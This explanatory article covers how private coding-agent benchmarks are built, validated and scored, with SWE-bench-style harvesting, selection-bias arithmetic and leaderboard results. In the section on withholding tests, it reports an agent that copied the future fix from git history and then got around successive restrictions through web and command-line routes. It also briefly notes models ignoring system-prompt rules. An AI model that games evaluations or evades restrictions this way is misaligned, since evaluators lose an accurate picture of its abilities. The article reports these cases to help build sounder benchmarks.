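# Private coding benchmarks built from one's own repositories

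## What a private coding benchmark is and how a bug fix becomes a task

A private coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that a person or organisation takes from their own past work and uses to compare AI coding agents. Most tasks began as bug fixes or new features that developers finished months or years ago. Someone restores the code to its state before the change, gives an agent a description of the problem, and checks whether the agent's solution works. The method comes from academic work on public code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 changes to popular open-source projects into tasks of this kind, and later builders have mostly followed its procedure.

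Software teams keep their code in a repository, which is a project's folder of files together with a record of every change to them. The record consists of commits, each of which is an individual change to a file or set of files, according to the glossary of the code-hosting service GitHub. Since the record is complete, anyone can "check out" an old commit, which returns every file to its state at that point. A developer who wants to change the shared code usually opens a pull request. As GitHub's *About pull requests* explains, this gathers the proposed change, its description, the reviewers' comments and the results of automated checks in one place, and the team merges the change into the main code once the reviewers are satisfied. Many pull requests also add tests, which are short programs that run a piece of the code on known inputs and report a pass or a fail.

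A coding agent is a large language model that can work on a repository by itself. The model alone only produces text. The software around it, the harness, gives it tools for running commands, searching the web and reading or editing files, as Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, describe. Claude Code and Codex are well-known examples. The same model can do noticeably better in one harness than in another, partly because model makers now train their models on the tools of their own harness. So the thing under comparison is really a configuration: a model, a harness, its settings and its instructions. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, call the software around the model a scaffold, and keep "evaluation harness" for the machinery that launches agents and checks their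 work.)

### Which configuration, on this code, at what cost

People build these benchmarks to make purchasing and engineering decisions. RepoGauge is one tool for this, and its *Evaluate coding agents on your own repositories* lists typical questions: which agent fixes the most bugs here, whether the premium model is worth its price, and whether a provider's model has got worse since last week. It recommends looking at the cost per solved task alongside the pass rate. Suppose one agent solves 30 of 50 tasks at $2 an attempt, and a cheaper one solves 25 at $0.40. The first costs $3.33 per solved task and the second $0.80, but the first agent's five extra solutions cost an additional $16 each. Whether they are worth that depends on what a developer's time costs.

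Meta's results show how much the answers can depend on a team's own code and tools. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Harvest, a benchmark of 132 tasks drawn from requests that Meta's developers had typed into a coding assistant. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. The top three (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) finished within about one percentage point of each other, no more than a single model's score varies between runs, so the benchmark gave no reason to prefer any of them. It was more useful for testing set-up. Developers at Meta write context files, which explain a codebase's conventions to an agent. Loading these files raised the solve rate of a simple harness by 6.4 points but made runs about 32% slower, and it did nothing for a harness with better tools. Gloaguen and colleagues had studied the same kind of file on public repositories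 and found no significant effect on success, while costs rose by over 20%. A team that relied on the public average might have missed a real gain, though 6.4 points on 132 tasks is only about eight tasks and the size of the gain is uncertain.

Builders usually give two reasons for making a private benchmark when public ones are free. One is contamination, the presence of a task or its solution in a model's training data. Ibragim Badertdinov, who runs the monthly public leaderboard SWE-rebench, explains in *SWE-rebench* (2026) that a benchmark's makers publish the questions along with the solutions, and the next generation of models may train on both. Such worries contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire SWE-bench Verified, long the standard public set. Badertdinov's remedy is to collect new public tasks every month. A company can more easily use its own code, which nobody outside has seen.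 Private benchmarks can still be contaminated, although codeprobe's makers, who built another harvesting tool, call this "impossible". A private repository often contains fixes copied from open-source projects, and every test run sends code to the model's provider, so the provider's terms on keeping and reusing that data matter.

The other reason is that public tasks don't look much like a given team's work. Jha and colleagues report that at Meta, most of the code is in languages other than Python, developers write terse requests full of internal names, and refactoring and feature work outweigh bug fixes. Public benchmarks also differ from each other more than their labels suggest. Shayanfar and colleagues profiled 2,487 tasks from five of them by how widely the original change spreads over the repository, how much it adds compared with what it removes, and how central the affected code is.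 Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these properties. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, though both consist mostly of bug fixes. A high bug-fixing score on one public benchmark is therefore weak evidence even about performance on another. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, its announcement of a public benchmark in which OpenAI later found faulty tasks, Scale AI advises engineering leaders that performance on their own internal repositories is the only true measure.

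### The SWE-bench recipe

When Jimenez and colleagues published their benchmark, the best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of its tasks. That score is now out of date, but the procedure for building the benchmark is still used.

1. *Find a merged fix that came with tests.* The researchers collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that edited a file with a word such as "test" in its path. This left 11,407.
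2. *Check out the base commit*, the recorded state of the code just before the change.
3. *Rebuild the dependencies of that date.* Old code often refuses to run with today's libraries. The researchers set up one environment for each release of each project, by hand, reading the installation guides to find the right Python version and packages. Builders now normally freeze the result in a Docker image, a packaged system with everything installed, which takes up one to ten gigabytes per task by Badertdinov's estimate. According to the survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), recent projects increasingly read the dependencies from the repository's own automation files, which already contain working instructions for installing and testing the code.
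4. *Write the brief*, the task description for the agent. SWE-bench uses the title and text of the issue, plus any comments that people posted before the first commit of the pull request. Later comments might discuss the solution.
5. *Withhold the tests and the fix.* A script splits the pull request by file path. Changes to test files become the hidden tests, and the rest becomes the reference fix.
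6. *Run the agent* on the brief and the old code. Since a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, evaluators such as Anthropic run several trials of each task.
7. *Apply the hidden tests.* The grader takes a fresh copy of the base commit, installs it, adds the hidden tests and the agent's change, and runs the tests.

Before any agent attempts a task, the builder runs the hidden tests without the reference fix and then with it, and keeps the task only if at least one test goes from failing to passing. In SWE-bench, this stage, including installation failures, removed most of the remaining candidates and left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 41 pull requests. The yield varied widely between projects. The web framework Django gave 850 tasks from 16,914 pull requests, and Flask gave 11 from 2,434. Gloaguen and colleagues used different filters and newer, smaller projects, and got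 138 tasks from 5,694 pull requests, almost the same rate as SWE-bench. A company with 2,000 pull requests in its repository might expect about 50 tasks, or fewer if its developers seldom write tests.

Step 5 is harder than it sounds because checking out an old commit changes the visible files but leaves later commits in the repository's history. Badertdinov reports that in one of his team's runs, Claude Code listed the full history with `git log --all`, found the future fix and copied it. After his team stripped the later history, the agent used a web tool to fetch the original discussion from GitHub, and after they restricted that tool, it did the same from the command line. A private repository has no public page to fetch, but it has internal equivalents. At Meta, agents keep access to the version-control system because they cannot work normally without it, so Jha and colleagues discard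 every request that mentions the solution by its identifier. For instance, a request to fix the failing checks on a particular change would lead the agent to the answer.

### The pass rule

The grader uses two sets of tests. *B* is the base commit with the hidden tests added, *R* is the reference fix, and *A* is the agent's change.

- The fail-to-pass tests are those that fail on *B* and pass on *B* + *R*.
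- The pass-to-pass tests are those that pass on *B* and also pass on *B* + *R*.

The agent has resolved the task if and only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes on *B* + *A*. There is no partial credit. In SWE-bench, a test missing from the output counts as a failure, and so does a change that the grader cannot apply to the code. The grader ignores tests that fail both with and without the reference fix. It also ignores tests that the reference fix breaks, since a developer may have changed the old behaviour on purpose.

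Fail-to-pass tests check the requested behaviour, and pass-to-pass tests catch damage to everything else. Jimenez and colleagues give names to the six possible combinations:

| | All pass-to-pass tests pass | Some pass-to-pass tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| All fail-to-pass tests pass | Resolved | Breaking resolved |
| Some fail-to-pass tests pass | Partially resolved | Work in progress |
| No fail-to-pass test passes | No-op | Regression |

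The protection the rule gives depends on the number of tests. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Running every test in a very large codebase takes a lot of compute, so Meta's Harvest selects a handful of relevant ones, and its median task has three in total. An agent could break a good deal of the codebase without failing any of them. Even with many tests, "resolved" means only that the tests passed. Shayanfar and colleagues note that it does not establish that the maintainers would accept the change.

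### One bug, three checks

Suppose a company's billing code splits invoices into equal instalments in whole cents. It splits an invoice of 10,000 cents into three instalments of 3,333, which loses one cent. A developer fixed this last year by adding the leftover cents to the first instalments, one each. The brief reads: "A customer paid all three instalments and the ledger still shows 0.01 outstanding. Instalments must add up to the invoice total and be as equal as whole cents allow."

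The test file from the pull request contains three tests. The *sum* test splits 10,000 cents three ways and checks that the parts add up to 10,000. The *fairness* test splits 10,001 cents three ways and checks that no two parts differ by more than one cent. The *even* test splits 9,000 cents three ways and checks that each part is 3,000. The builder now makes three checks before giving the task to any agent.

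The base commit alone has to fail, and it fails the sum test because the parts add up to 9,999. It passes the other two tests, including the fairness test, because all three parts are 3,333. The fairness test is therefore a pass-to-pass test, even though the developer wrote it for this fix.

The base commit with the reference fix applied has to pass the tests. For 10,001 cents, the fixed code returns 3,334, 3,334 and 3,333, and all three tests pass. This shows that the task is solvable in this environment. If a library were missing from the rebuilt system, the reference fix would fail, and so would every agent.

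Finally, the builder submits an empty change and grades it exactly like an agent's work. It has to fail.

| Code under test | Sum | Fairness | Even | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base commit alone | fail | pass | pass | fails, as it should |
| Base commit with reference fix | pass | pass | pass | resolved, as it should be |
| Empty change, through the grader | fail | pass | pass | not resolved, as it should be |
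| Agent 1: all leftover cents to the first instalment | pass | fail | pass | not resolved |
| Agent 2: leftover cents to the last instalments | pass | pass | pass | resolved |

Agent 1 splits the invoice of 10,001 cents into 3,335, 3,333 and 3,333. The change passes the fail-to-pass test because the total is right, but it fails the task because the split is less equal than it could be. Agent 2 made a different choice from the developer's and passes, as it should.

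Grading an empty change can give a different result from the first check, even though both run the tests on the unchanged base commit. In Meta's distributed build system, tests sometimes failed on the old code because of a timeout or a crashed machine, and an early version of the pipeline recorded these as fail-to-pass tests. During grading, the machines worked and the tests passed whatever the agent had done, inflating solve rates. Jha and colleagues now run each candidate test three times on the old code, treat the first two runs as a warm-up, and accept the test only if the third run fails with no sign of an infrastructure error in its log. Running an empty change through the real grader can catch the same fault in one run, though a single run can miss a test that fails only intermittently.

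The three checks don't test *why* the old code fails. Suppose the developer had put the new logic in a helper function named `allocate_cents` and the sum test called it directly. The test would fail on the base commit, because the function doesn't exist there, and pass with the reference fix, so all three checks would succeed. But an agent with correct arithmetic would still fail the task unless it happened to choose the same name. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which presents an automated harvesting system, calls these "error2pass" cases and finds that they make models look weaker than they are. Jimenez and colleagues had met the problem earlier and discarded every task whose pre-fix log contained the Python errors that a missing name produces.

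### Why features are harder to harvest

That precaution works for bug fixes, which mostly repair functions that already exist. A new feature usually adds new functions, and its tests have to call them by name. Suppose the same invented company added payment plans, and the hidden tests call `create_plan(invoice, parts=4)`. The request "let customers choose how many instalments they pay" doesn't name that function. An agent might reasonably write a class instead, or let the customer choose dates and calculate the number of parts from them. Either design would satisfy the request, but the tests would crash on both.

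The brief for a feature therefore has to specify more, and builders have handled this in several ways. *FEA-Bench* (2025), a set of 1,401 feature tasks from 83 repositories, gives the agent the signatures of the new functions (their names, inputs and outputs) and their short documentation, both taken from the original change. FeatureBench, one of the other sets that Shayanfar and colleagues studied, deletes working code from a repository and in most tasks leaves the empty function headers in place. FeatBench, also in their study, avoids the difficulty by accepting only features that modify existing functions without adding or removing any. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each brief under six headings, one of them a specification, and told it not to give away the solution. They then read all 138 rewritten briefs and found no leaks.

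Every such hint does part of the agent's work for it. Deciding where a feature belongs and what to call its parts is a large share of what a developer does, and Shayanfar and colleagues point out that a team that tests only with signatures supplied learns little about how an agent handles requests without them. A private benchmark can often avoid these hints by testing the feature through an interface that already existed, such as a web address or a command that customers use. The agent can then structure the code behind that interface as it likes. This only works if the old code had such an interface, and the brief must still state the exact behaviour expected there.

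Feature solutions also vary more in size. On the tasks it resolved, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote larger changes than the developers did on FeatBench and smaller ones on FeatureBench. Some of that difference surely reflects how the two benchmarks were built, since FeatureBench requires at least 100 deleted lines per task. But the variation still makes similarity to the reference solution a poor measure of whether a feature is correct.

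### Changes that cannot become tasks

The largest loss of candidate tasks comes from changes without tests, which SWE-bench drops. Gloaguen and colleagues instead added tests afterwards, because most pull requests in the smaller projects they used had none. A language model wrote tests from the brief and the reference fix, a script confirmed that they failed before the fix and passed after it, and the researchers read them and rewrote those that fitted the reference fix too closely. The final tests exercised 75% of the changed code on average, and 2.5% in the worst case. A team doing this on its own code has the advantage of knowing what each change was for.

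Tests can't check some kinds of work, so Jha and colleagues filter out requests for documentation, explanations of code and purely visual tweaks. They sort requests with a language model, which agreed with the consensus of two engineers on 87 of 100 requests. The engineers had agreed with each other on 85% before discussing them, so the distinction is not always clear. For phone apps, where much of the behaviour is on the screen, the CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, compiled each agent's program, took screenshots of its pages and had another model compare them with the request. They did this to select training data. A benchmark that graded this way would depend on a model judge, whose verdicts may be unreliable.

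Many older changes can't become tasks because their dependencies have been lost. Automated tools can rebuild environments cheaply but not reliably. The system in *SWE-Factory* produced valid tasks from 269 of 671 issues, about 40%, at under five cents each. The problem is worse at large companies, where Jha and colleagues call it the "time travel" problem. At Meta, an old commit may be impossible to run even if its code is perfectly preserved, because compilers and command-line tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and code search and similar services index only the current code and can't be rolled back.

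Tasks are also lost when their tests call external services, because a service may have changed or disappeared, or may be temporarily down. Badertdinov describes a related problem with the clock. Several of his team's images started up with dates in the 1970s, and tests that depended on the time failed for reasons unrelated to any agent. A builder can sometimes substitute recorded replies from the service and a fixed date, but otherwise has to drop the task.

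These exclusions leave tasks from the better-tested and more self-contained parts of a codebase. If a team's worst problems are in an untested payment integration, its benchmark will include few tasks from that code.

### Tools for harvesting, and Change2Task

Several tools now automate this process. codeprobe is a free command-line program that rates a repository's suitability, extracts tasks from its merged pull requests, runs agents on them, and ranks the configurations. Users can cap spending and set the number of repeats, and a separate procedure handles repositories whose history is too short or too compressed to mine. RepoGauge looks for commits that resemble bug fixes, lets a person review the candidates, and runs the human fixes through the grader before testing any agent, so that a broken task doesn't count against a model. It can also train a small decision tree that sends easy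 tasks to cheap models. According to Vals AI's *Turn Your GitHub Repository into A Custom Benchmark*, customers of its hosted service, Vals Smith, connect a repository and choose models and harnesses. The service rejects candidates with fragile infrastructure or unclear behaviour and keeps only tasks whose hidden tests fail before the original fix and pass after it. These accounts come from the tools' makers, and none of them reports how often the resulting tasks are wrong. The examples in codeprobe's documentation extract five or ten tasks at a time, so each task is worth twenty or ten percentage points of the score.

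The most thorough published attempt, Microsoft's *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoids old environments by undoing a merged pull request on the current code, which already builds and runs. Meta's Harvest does this too, but only when the change reverses cleanly. Change2Task tries three methods in order. In the billing example, it would first apply the developer's fix in reverse. If someone had since moved or re-indented the function, it would find the matching block in the current file and replace it with the old version. If the team had rewritten the billing code, a coding agent (Claude Code with Opus 4.8) would get up to four attempts at reintroducing the lost-cent bug without disturbing anything else.

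The validation has one more stage than SWE-bench's. The target tests must pass on the current code, fail once the tool has removed the fix, and pass again after the tool restores it. Tests of neighbouring behaviour must pass at every stage. The first stage is the added one, and it shows that the environment works before the tool changes the code. The tool also compares the size and scope of the restoring change with those of the developer's original and rejects tasks that have become trivial or sprawling.

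The method produced 900 tasks from 1,130 candidate changes. Plain reversal accounted for 95, matching blocks for 190, and the agent for 615, so a model helped write the broken code in about two thirds of the tasks. The 80% recovery rate does not apply to a raw repository, because the candidates came from 12 public benchmark collections and already had usable tests. The researchers ran four agents on the original and rebuilt tasks to check whether both versions measure the same thing. The agents solved 41.1% of each version, and the outcome for a given agent and task matched 89.7% of the time. Some of the mismatches are presumably ordinary run-to-run variance. Sharing environments between tasks cut setup time by 58% and storage by 71%, but total cost by only 11%, because the agent's rewriting also costs money.

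Qi and colleagues then built 1,000 tasks from 11 private repositories. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14.6% of them at least once in three runs. Incomplete briefs may explain part of this low score, so it doesn't prove that private code is much harder. Private pull requests often have no linked issue and little description, and for 727 of the tasks the brief was just the tidied title of the pull request. Nearly half of the tasks were features, and a title often leaves out names and behaviour that the hidden tests depend on.

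## Edward Yang's benchmark of requests a model failed

Anyone who codes with a language model leaves a record of their work in their conversations with it, as well as in their pull requests. Each request in those conversations already describes a task in the developer's own words. In April 2025 Edward Yang, an engineer who works on the machine-learning library PyTorch and blogs as ezyang, argued in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* that developers should turn some of these requests into tests. Yang keeps a request only if a leading model got it wrong. This makes the benchmark easy to build and good at exposing a model's recurring mistakes, but it biases any comparison between models.

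### Carlini's nearly 100 questions

Yang took the idea from Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind. In *My benchmark for large language models* (2024), Carlini published nearly 100 tests drawn from past conversations with models, such as converting a Python function to faster C or explaining compressed JavaScript. Each test is a short chain of steps in a small language that Carlini wrote for the benchmark. In one, the model must write a C program that draws an American flag. The grader extracts the code, runs it in a container, prompts a second model to identify the flag in the picture, and checks the answer for "United States" or "USA".

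Carlini mostly left the questions as first typed, carelessly worded or not, to find out how models handle ordinary use. A failure is therefore weak evidence. In the notes that accompany the code, *Yet Another Applied LLM Benchmark*, Carlini explains that a model may fail because the question was ambiguous or because it gave a correct function an unexpected name, whereas it can hardly pass by luck. Contributors must not try out their tests on models while writing them, and Carlini doesn't want "gotcha" tests designed to show models failing. Carlini also warns readers against using the results to decide which model is more capable. (In mid-2024, GPT-4o passed 49% of the tests and Claude 3 Opus 43%.)

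### Yang's rule and the agg_to_text task

Yang's rule for admitting tasks is close to the opposite. Yang codes as usual and considers adding a request whenever a leading model fails it at the first attempt. This rule selects for difficulty, because Yang thought the request easy enough for a model and the failure shows that it wasn't trivial. If later models solve every task, Yang is happy that models have improved.

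Writing the test takes most of the effort, but Yang can start from the wrong code and the observation that convinced Yang it was wrong. Yang turns that observation into an automatic check, often with a model's help, and reruns the suite when a new model comes out or a prompt changes. Yang also looks for a model or prompt that passes, because a check that nothing passes may be broken. In a harvested task, the reference fix shows that the check can be passed.

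In one task, agg_to_text, Yang wanted to convert a recording of a terminal session into a series of plain-text frames. The only program for such conversions, agg, produced animated GIFs, so Yang gave a model agg's source code and asked for a new program that would write text instead. Converters can differ in how much the screen must change to count as a new frame, and the model's program didn't follow agg's behaviour exactly. While writing the test, Yang found that explaining in the prompt how agg batches frames fixed this. Yang still left the explanation out of the task, reasoning that a model given the source code shouldn't need it.

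That is reasonable to want from a model, but the task now partly measures whether the model guesses that Yang wanted an exact copy of agg's timing. A sensible converter that grouped the frames differently would fail.

### Codebase tasks and transcript tasks

agg_to_text is a one-shot task, in which a single prompt leads to a complete program. Most of Yang's coding with models consisted of changes to existing projects, and for these Yang had only begun to adapt Carlini's framework. The post sketches two ways of doing it.

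For a *codebase task*, the developer records the current commit when making the request. To test a new model, the developer checks out that commit and has the whole agent work on the request again. The old code has to run, as in the SWE-bench recipe, so Yang recommends lockfiles, which record the exact version of every library. A codebase task tests the complete configuration, including whether the agent finds the right files.

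For a *transcript task*, the developer saves only the conversation up to the critical reply and asks a model for the next message. This is much lighter than saving the full codebase, since the files the agent read are already in the conversation. But the developer can't run the resulting change without the codebase, so the check has to look for something visible in the text. Yang's example is a model that keeps wrapping code in `try` and `except` blocks that suppress errors, so the program continues silently after a fault. A developer could collect transcripts in which the model did this, replay them, and count how often it does it again. The developer could then add a rule against it to the model's instructions and repeat the count to measure whether the rule works. Yang had regularly caught models doing things that the system prompt forbade, and particularly wanted to know whether such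 rules work.

Transcript tasks are less suitable for comparing models because a saved conversation contains the choices of the model that produced it. Another model might have read different files and never reached the same point. Yang expects this problem to be worst with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The developer also needs a coding tool that shows the full prompts it sends, which ruled out most popular closed-source editors in 2025.

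### Scoring an assistant by what the developer commits

Both of Yang's designs need a separate check for each task. TensorZero, which makes open-source software for logging and routing calls to models, avoided this by treating the developer's next commit as the answer. TensorZero's *Automatically Evaluating AI Coding Assistants with Each Git Commit* describes a small program that runs after every commit, collects the replies that the code editor Cursor received since the previous commit, and measures how much of the code in those replies the developer kept.

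The program parses both pieces of code into syntax trees, whose nodes are things like functions, variables and operations. Comparing them as plain text would be misleading, because changing `a + b * c` to `(a + b) * c` adds only two characters but changes the result, while renaming a function can change dozens of characters without affecting behaviour. The distance between two trees is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabels needed to turn one into the other. For each generated snippet, the program finds the closest match in the commit and divides the distance by the snippet's size. The score is 1 minus the average of these ratios. If a reply contains a 40-node snippet that the developer kept with six edits and another that the developer kept unchanged, the ratios are 0.15 and 0, and the reply scores 0.925.

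This method counts replies that the developer kept as well as those thrown away, so it doesn't select for failure. But it measures whether code is kept, not whether it is correct, so a model gets full marks for a bug that the developer commits unchanged. Good design advice may score badly because none of it ends up as code. Developers may also send their hardest requests to the model they trust most, so TensorZero recommends assigning models at random. Its only published comparison is preliminary and covers only its chief technology officer, who got worse results from GPT-4.1 than from o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A new model also has to be used in daily work before this method can score it, whereas Yang can run his saved tasks on the day the model is released.

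### How collecting failures biases the score

Suppose a developer uses model A every day and makes 1,000 requests. Half are routine, and A solves each of these with probability 0.9. The other half are hard, and A solves each with probability 0.5. A's expected success rate is therefore 70%, with 50 expected failures on routine requests and 250 on hard ones. The developer follows Yang's rule and saves all 300 failed requests.

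The developer runs A on the collection again, unchanged. A should solve 45 of the 50 routine tasks and 125 of the 250 hard ones, or about 57% of the total. Model B is just as good overall, but its strengths are unrelated to A's, so the requests that A failed are no harder for B than any others, and it scores 70%. The 13-point gap comes entirely from the way the developer collected the tasks. B would score higher than A even if its true average were 60%, ten points below A's.

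The size of the bias depends on how similar the models are. Let *p* be A's chance of solving a randomly chosen request, *q* be B's, and *μ*<sub>A</sub> and *μ*<sub>B</sub> be their averages. A request enters the collection with probability 1 − *p*, so A's expected score on a rerun is E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / E[1 − *p*]. This and the matching expression for B simplify to:

- A's score = *μ*<sub>A</sub> − Var(*p*) / (1 − *μ*<sub>A</sub>)
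- B's score = *μ*<sub>B</sub> − Cov(*p*, *q*) / (1 − *μ*<sub>A</sub>)

In the example, Var(*p*) is 0.04 and 1 − *μ*<sub>A</sub> is 0.3, so A's score drops by 13 points. B's score doesn't drop, because the covariance is zero. If each request were as hard for B as for A, the covariance would equal the variance, both models would score 57%, and the comparison would be fair. Real models presumably fall somewhere between. With a correlation of 0.5 and the same spread of difficulty, B would score 63%, an undeserved lead of nearly seven points. The developer can't correct for this from the collection alone, because it leaves out the requests that A solved.

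In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on tests of language understanding. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove the questions that were easy for it, then ranked all 18 on the rest. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking on the set filtered with it, and none rose. The researchers also looked at ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to make a chosen model fail, which is closer to what Yang does. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance in the two rounds aimed at it. These were small models choosing between fixed answers, so the effect on coding agents could be larger or smaller.

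Selecting on noisy results can also make a model look better than it is. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the scores of the models at the top of 14 benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 points, because some of those models owe their place partly to luck.

Yang's rule also raises the share of bad tasks in the collection. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, sorts apparent model errors into three kinds: a wrong answer, a right answer that the grader rejected, and a defective question or reference solution. Yang judges the first failure by hand, which should catch many mistaken rejections, but an unclear request can still look like a model's failure. Suppose 5% of requests are so vague that every model fails them, and model A fails 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, the developer would save 50 vague ones and 285 others, making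 about 15% of the collection vague. Phang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used models to filter questions. The stronger the model, the more the human annotators had disagreed about the questions that remained.

### Testing prompts and finding recurrent failures

The collection is still useful for improving the set-up around one model, provided the developer allows for luck. Every task in it starts as a failure, so A's score rises from 0% to 57% on the first rerun even if nobody has changed anything. A developer who edited a prompt before that rerun could easily credit the edit for the rise. Running the old and new prompts several times each on the same tasks would help separate the edit's effect from luck. The new prompt might also break requests that A used to handle well, but the collection would not reveal this because it contains no request that A solved at the first attempt.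 Adding some would give the collection a rough equivalent of pass-to-pass tests.

To find recurrent failures, the developer can repeat each failed request before saving it. The table shows the effect in the example.

| Tasks in the suite | Share that are hard for A | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Requests A failed once | 83% | 57% | 70% |
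| Requests A failed twice | 96% | 52% | 70% |

Requiring a second failure removes most of the routine requests that A got wrong by bad luck. This makes the suite a better list of A's real weaknesses but a worse basis for comparing A with B. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several models at once, which may reduce the unfairness to each but would still favour ambiguous questions. A developer choosing between models does better to sample requests without regard to which model failed them.

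### The case for publishing, and its cost

Yang wants people to publish these suites. The standard benchmarks of early 2025 leaned towards contest puzzles, teaching exercises and bug fixes, and Yang thought the resulting models would do well in a job interview but fail at real work. Published failures would show model makers what users need. They would also help developers of small open models, who lack high-quality data. Yang hopes there could eventually be a "Wikipedia of Coding Benchmarks" from which anyone could pick problems resembling their own.

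Publishing a benchmark also risks contamination. Carlini said in an August 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space that an unpopular benchmark has some protection, because nobody is likely to have optimised a model for it. Carlini hoped that others would write their own tests instead of adopting the published ones. Carlini doesn't mind if a model has memorised an answer, as long as the answer is right. That is reasonable for a question one will ask again, such as the name of a Python method, but less reasonable for agg_to_text, which Yang has no reason to request again and which is useful only as a sample of similar work.

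The coding-agent company Cline has since built a similar public collection, cline-bench. According to *Cline Launches Real-World Benchmark for AI Coding Agents* (2025), it gathers open-source tasks in which an agent needed a person to step in, and packages them as environments for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Cline committed $1 million to support contributing maintainers and excluded private code by default. The same tasks serve as both tests and training material from the start. A developer who wants to share failures and still have a usable benchmark could publish some tasks and keep the rest private.

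### What Yang and Carlini did next

None of Yang's later posts on AI coding, up to mid-2026, is about the benchmark. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (December 2025), Yang wrote that models constantly add needless `try` and `catch` blocks, so the bad habit from the transcript example had persisted. By then Yang was handling it in code review, commenting on a colleague's code mainly to agree with them on what counts as too defensive, since a model could make the correction by itself. In *AI-assisted programming for spmd_types* (2026), Yang describes writing a whole project with AI while reading every line, which had become the slowest step. Yang worries less in that post about small bugs, which are easy to fix later, than about public interfaces and overall architecture, which a one-shot test of a program's output reveals little about.

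Carlini, now at Anthropic, later used a single very large task as a benchmark. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes asking successive Claude 4 models to write a C compiler from scratch. Early Opus 4 models barely produced a working one. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project. With Opus 4.6, 16 agents working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, in two weeks and for just under $20,000.

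Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because unsupervised agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are even slightly wrong. The finished compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but even with every optimisation switched on, it produced less efficient code than the standard compiler GCC does with none.

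## Bug Hunt Bench: 105 fixed bugs put back into two codebases

The brief for a harvested task describes what is wrong or what to build, but developers would also like agents to find faults that nobody has reported. To test whether they can, Pawel Huryn hid 105 bugs in two working programs for *Bug Hunt Bench* and asked agents to find and fix as many as possible. Huryn, who writes The Product Compass, a newsletter for product managers, had published results from 210 runs of 43 models by 8 October 2026.

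### Reversing old fixes

One program is an extension for the code editor VS Code, with about 28,000 lines of TypeScript and 45 of the bugs. The other is a learning-management system, a website where schools and companies run courses, with about 60,000 lines and 60 bugs. Most of the bugs are real ones that the programs' developers had fixed. Huryn removed the fixes and kept them for the answer key.

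In the billing example, this would mean deleting the code that shares out the leftover cents. The sum test would then fail and reveal the bug. Huryn disabled tests of this kind, so both test suites still pass. The agent gets no customer complaint to start from, only a prompt warning that someone has planted subtle bugs, that the tests pass anyway, and that some tests no longer catch what they used to. Despite this warning, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, spent 55 seconds on the editor extension and, after the tests passed, reported that it had found nothing to change.

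Change2Task also reverses old fixes, but one at a time, and only where a test can detect the bug. Huryn relies on a judge instead of tests, so the benchmark can include bugs in untested code, and two working installations are enough for all 105. But reversing a fix may leave traces that can make the planted bug easier to spot than the original was. Later code may depend on the corrected behaviour, and a comment or help page may still describe it.

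Huryn doesn't name the two repositories or their owner, and doesn't explain how individual bugs were picked or where the few that aren't reversed fixes came from. Outsiders can't tell whether the selection favours certain kinds of bug, or whether the code is public and so at risk of contamination. If the developers first found some of the bugs with a coding agent, later versions of the same model might find them again more easily.

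### Grading the change and ignoring the report

Each agent edits the code and writes a report of the bugs it found. A language model then compares the agent's diff (the lines it changed) with the answer key, without knowing which model wrote the diff. Only complete fixes of planted bugs count toward the score. The results list partial fixes separately, along with bugs that an agent described but didn't fix.

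GPT-5.5 judges most models, and Grok 4.7 judges OpenAI's, because Huryn doesn't let a model judge itself or a closely related one. This guards against favouritism, one of several possible biases in model judges. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's models therefore have different judges, and one may be stricter than the other.

These are some of the results from September and October 2026. Each model ran at its highest reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much it thinks before acting, except Haiku 4.5, which doesn't have that setting.

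| Model | Average bugs fixed, of 105 | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51.3 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.3 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 29.3 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Sonnet 5.5 has the highest score on the leaderboard, but it was slow. In its first run on the editor extension, it wrote a report after 66 minutes, then spent another 129 checking and revising. Opus 5.5 finished the extension in 26 to 37 minutes. According to Sonnet's report, it wrote a test for every fix and confirmed that the test failed without the fix, much as a benchmark builder checks a harvested task. A full Sonnet run took nearly five hours on average and cost about $154 at list prices.

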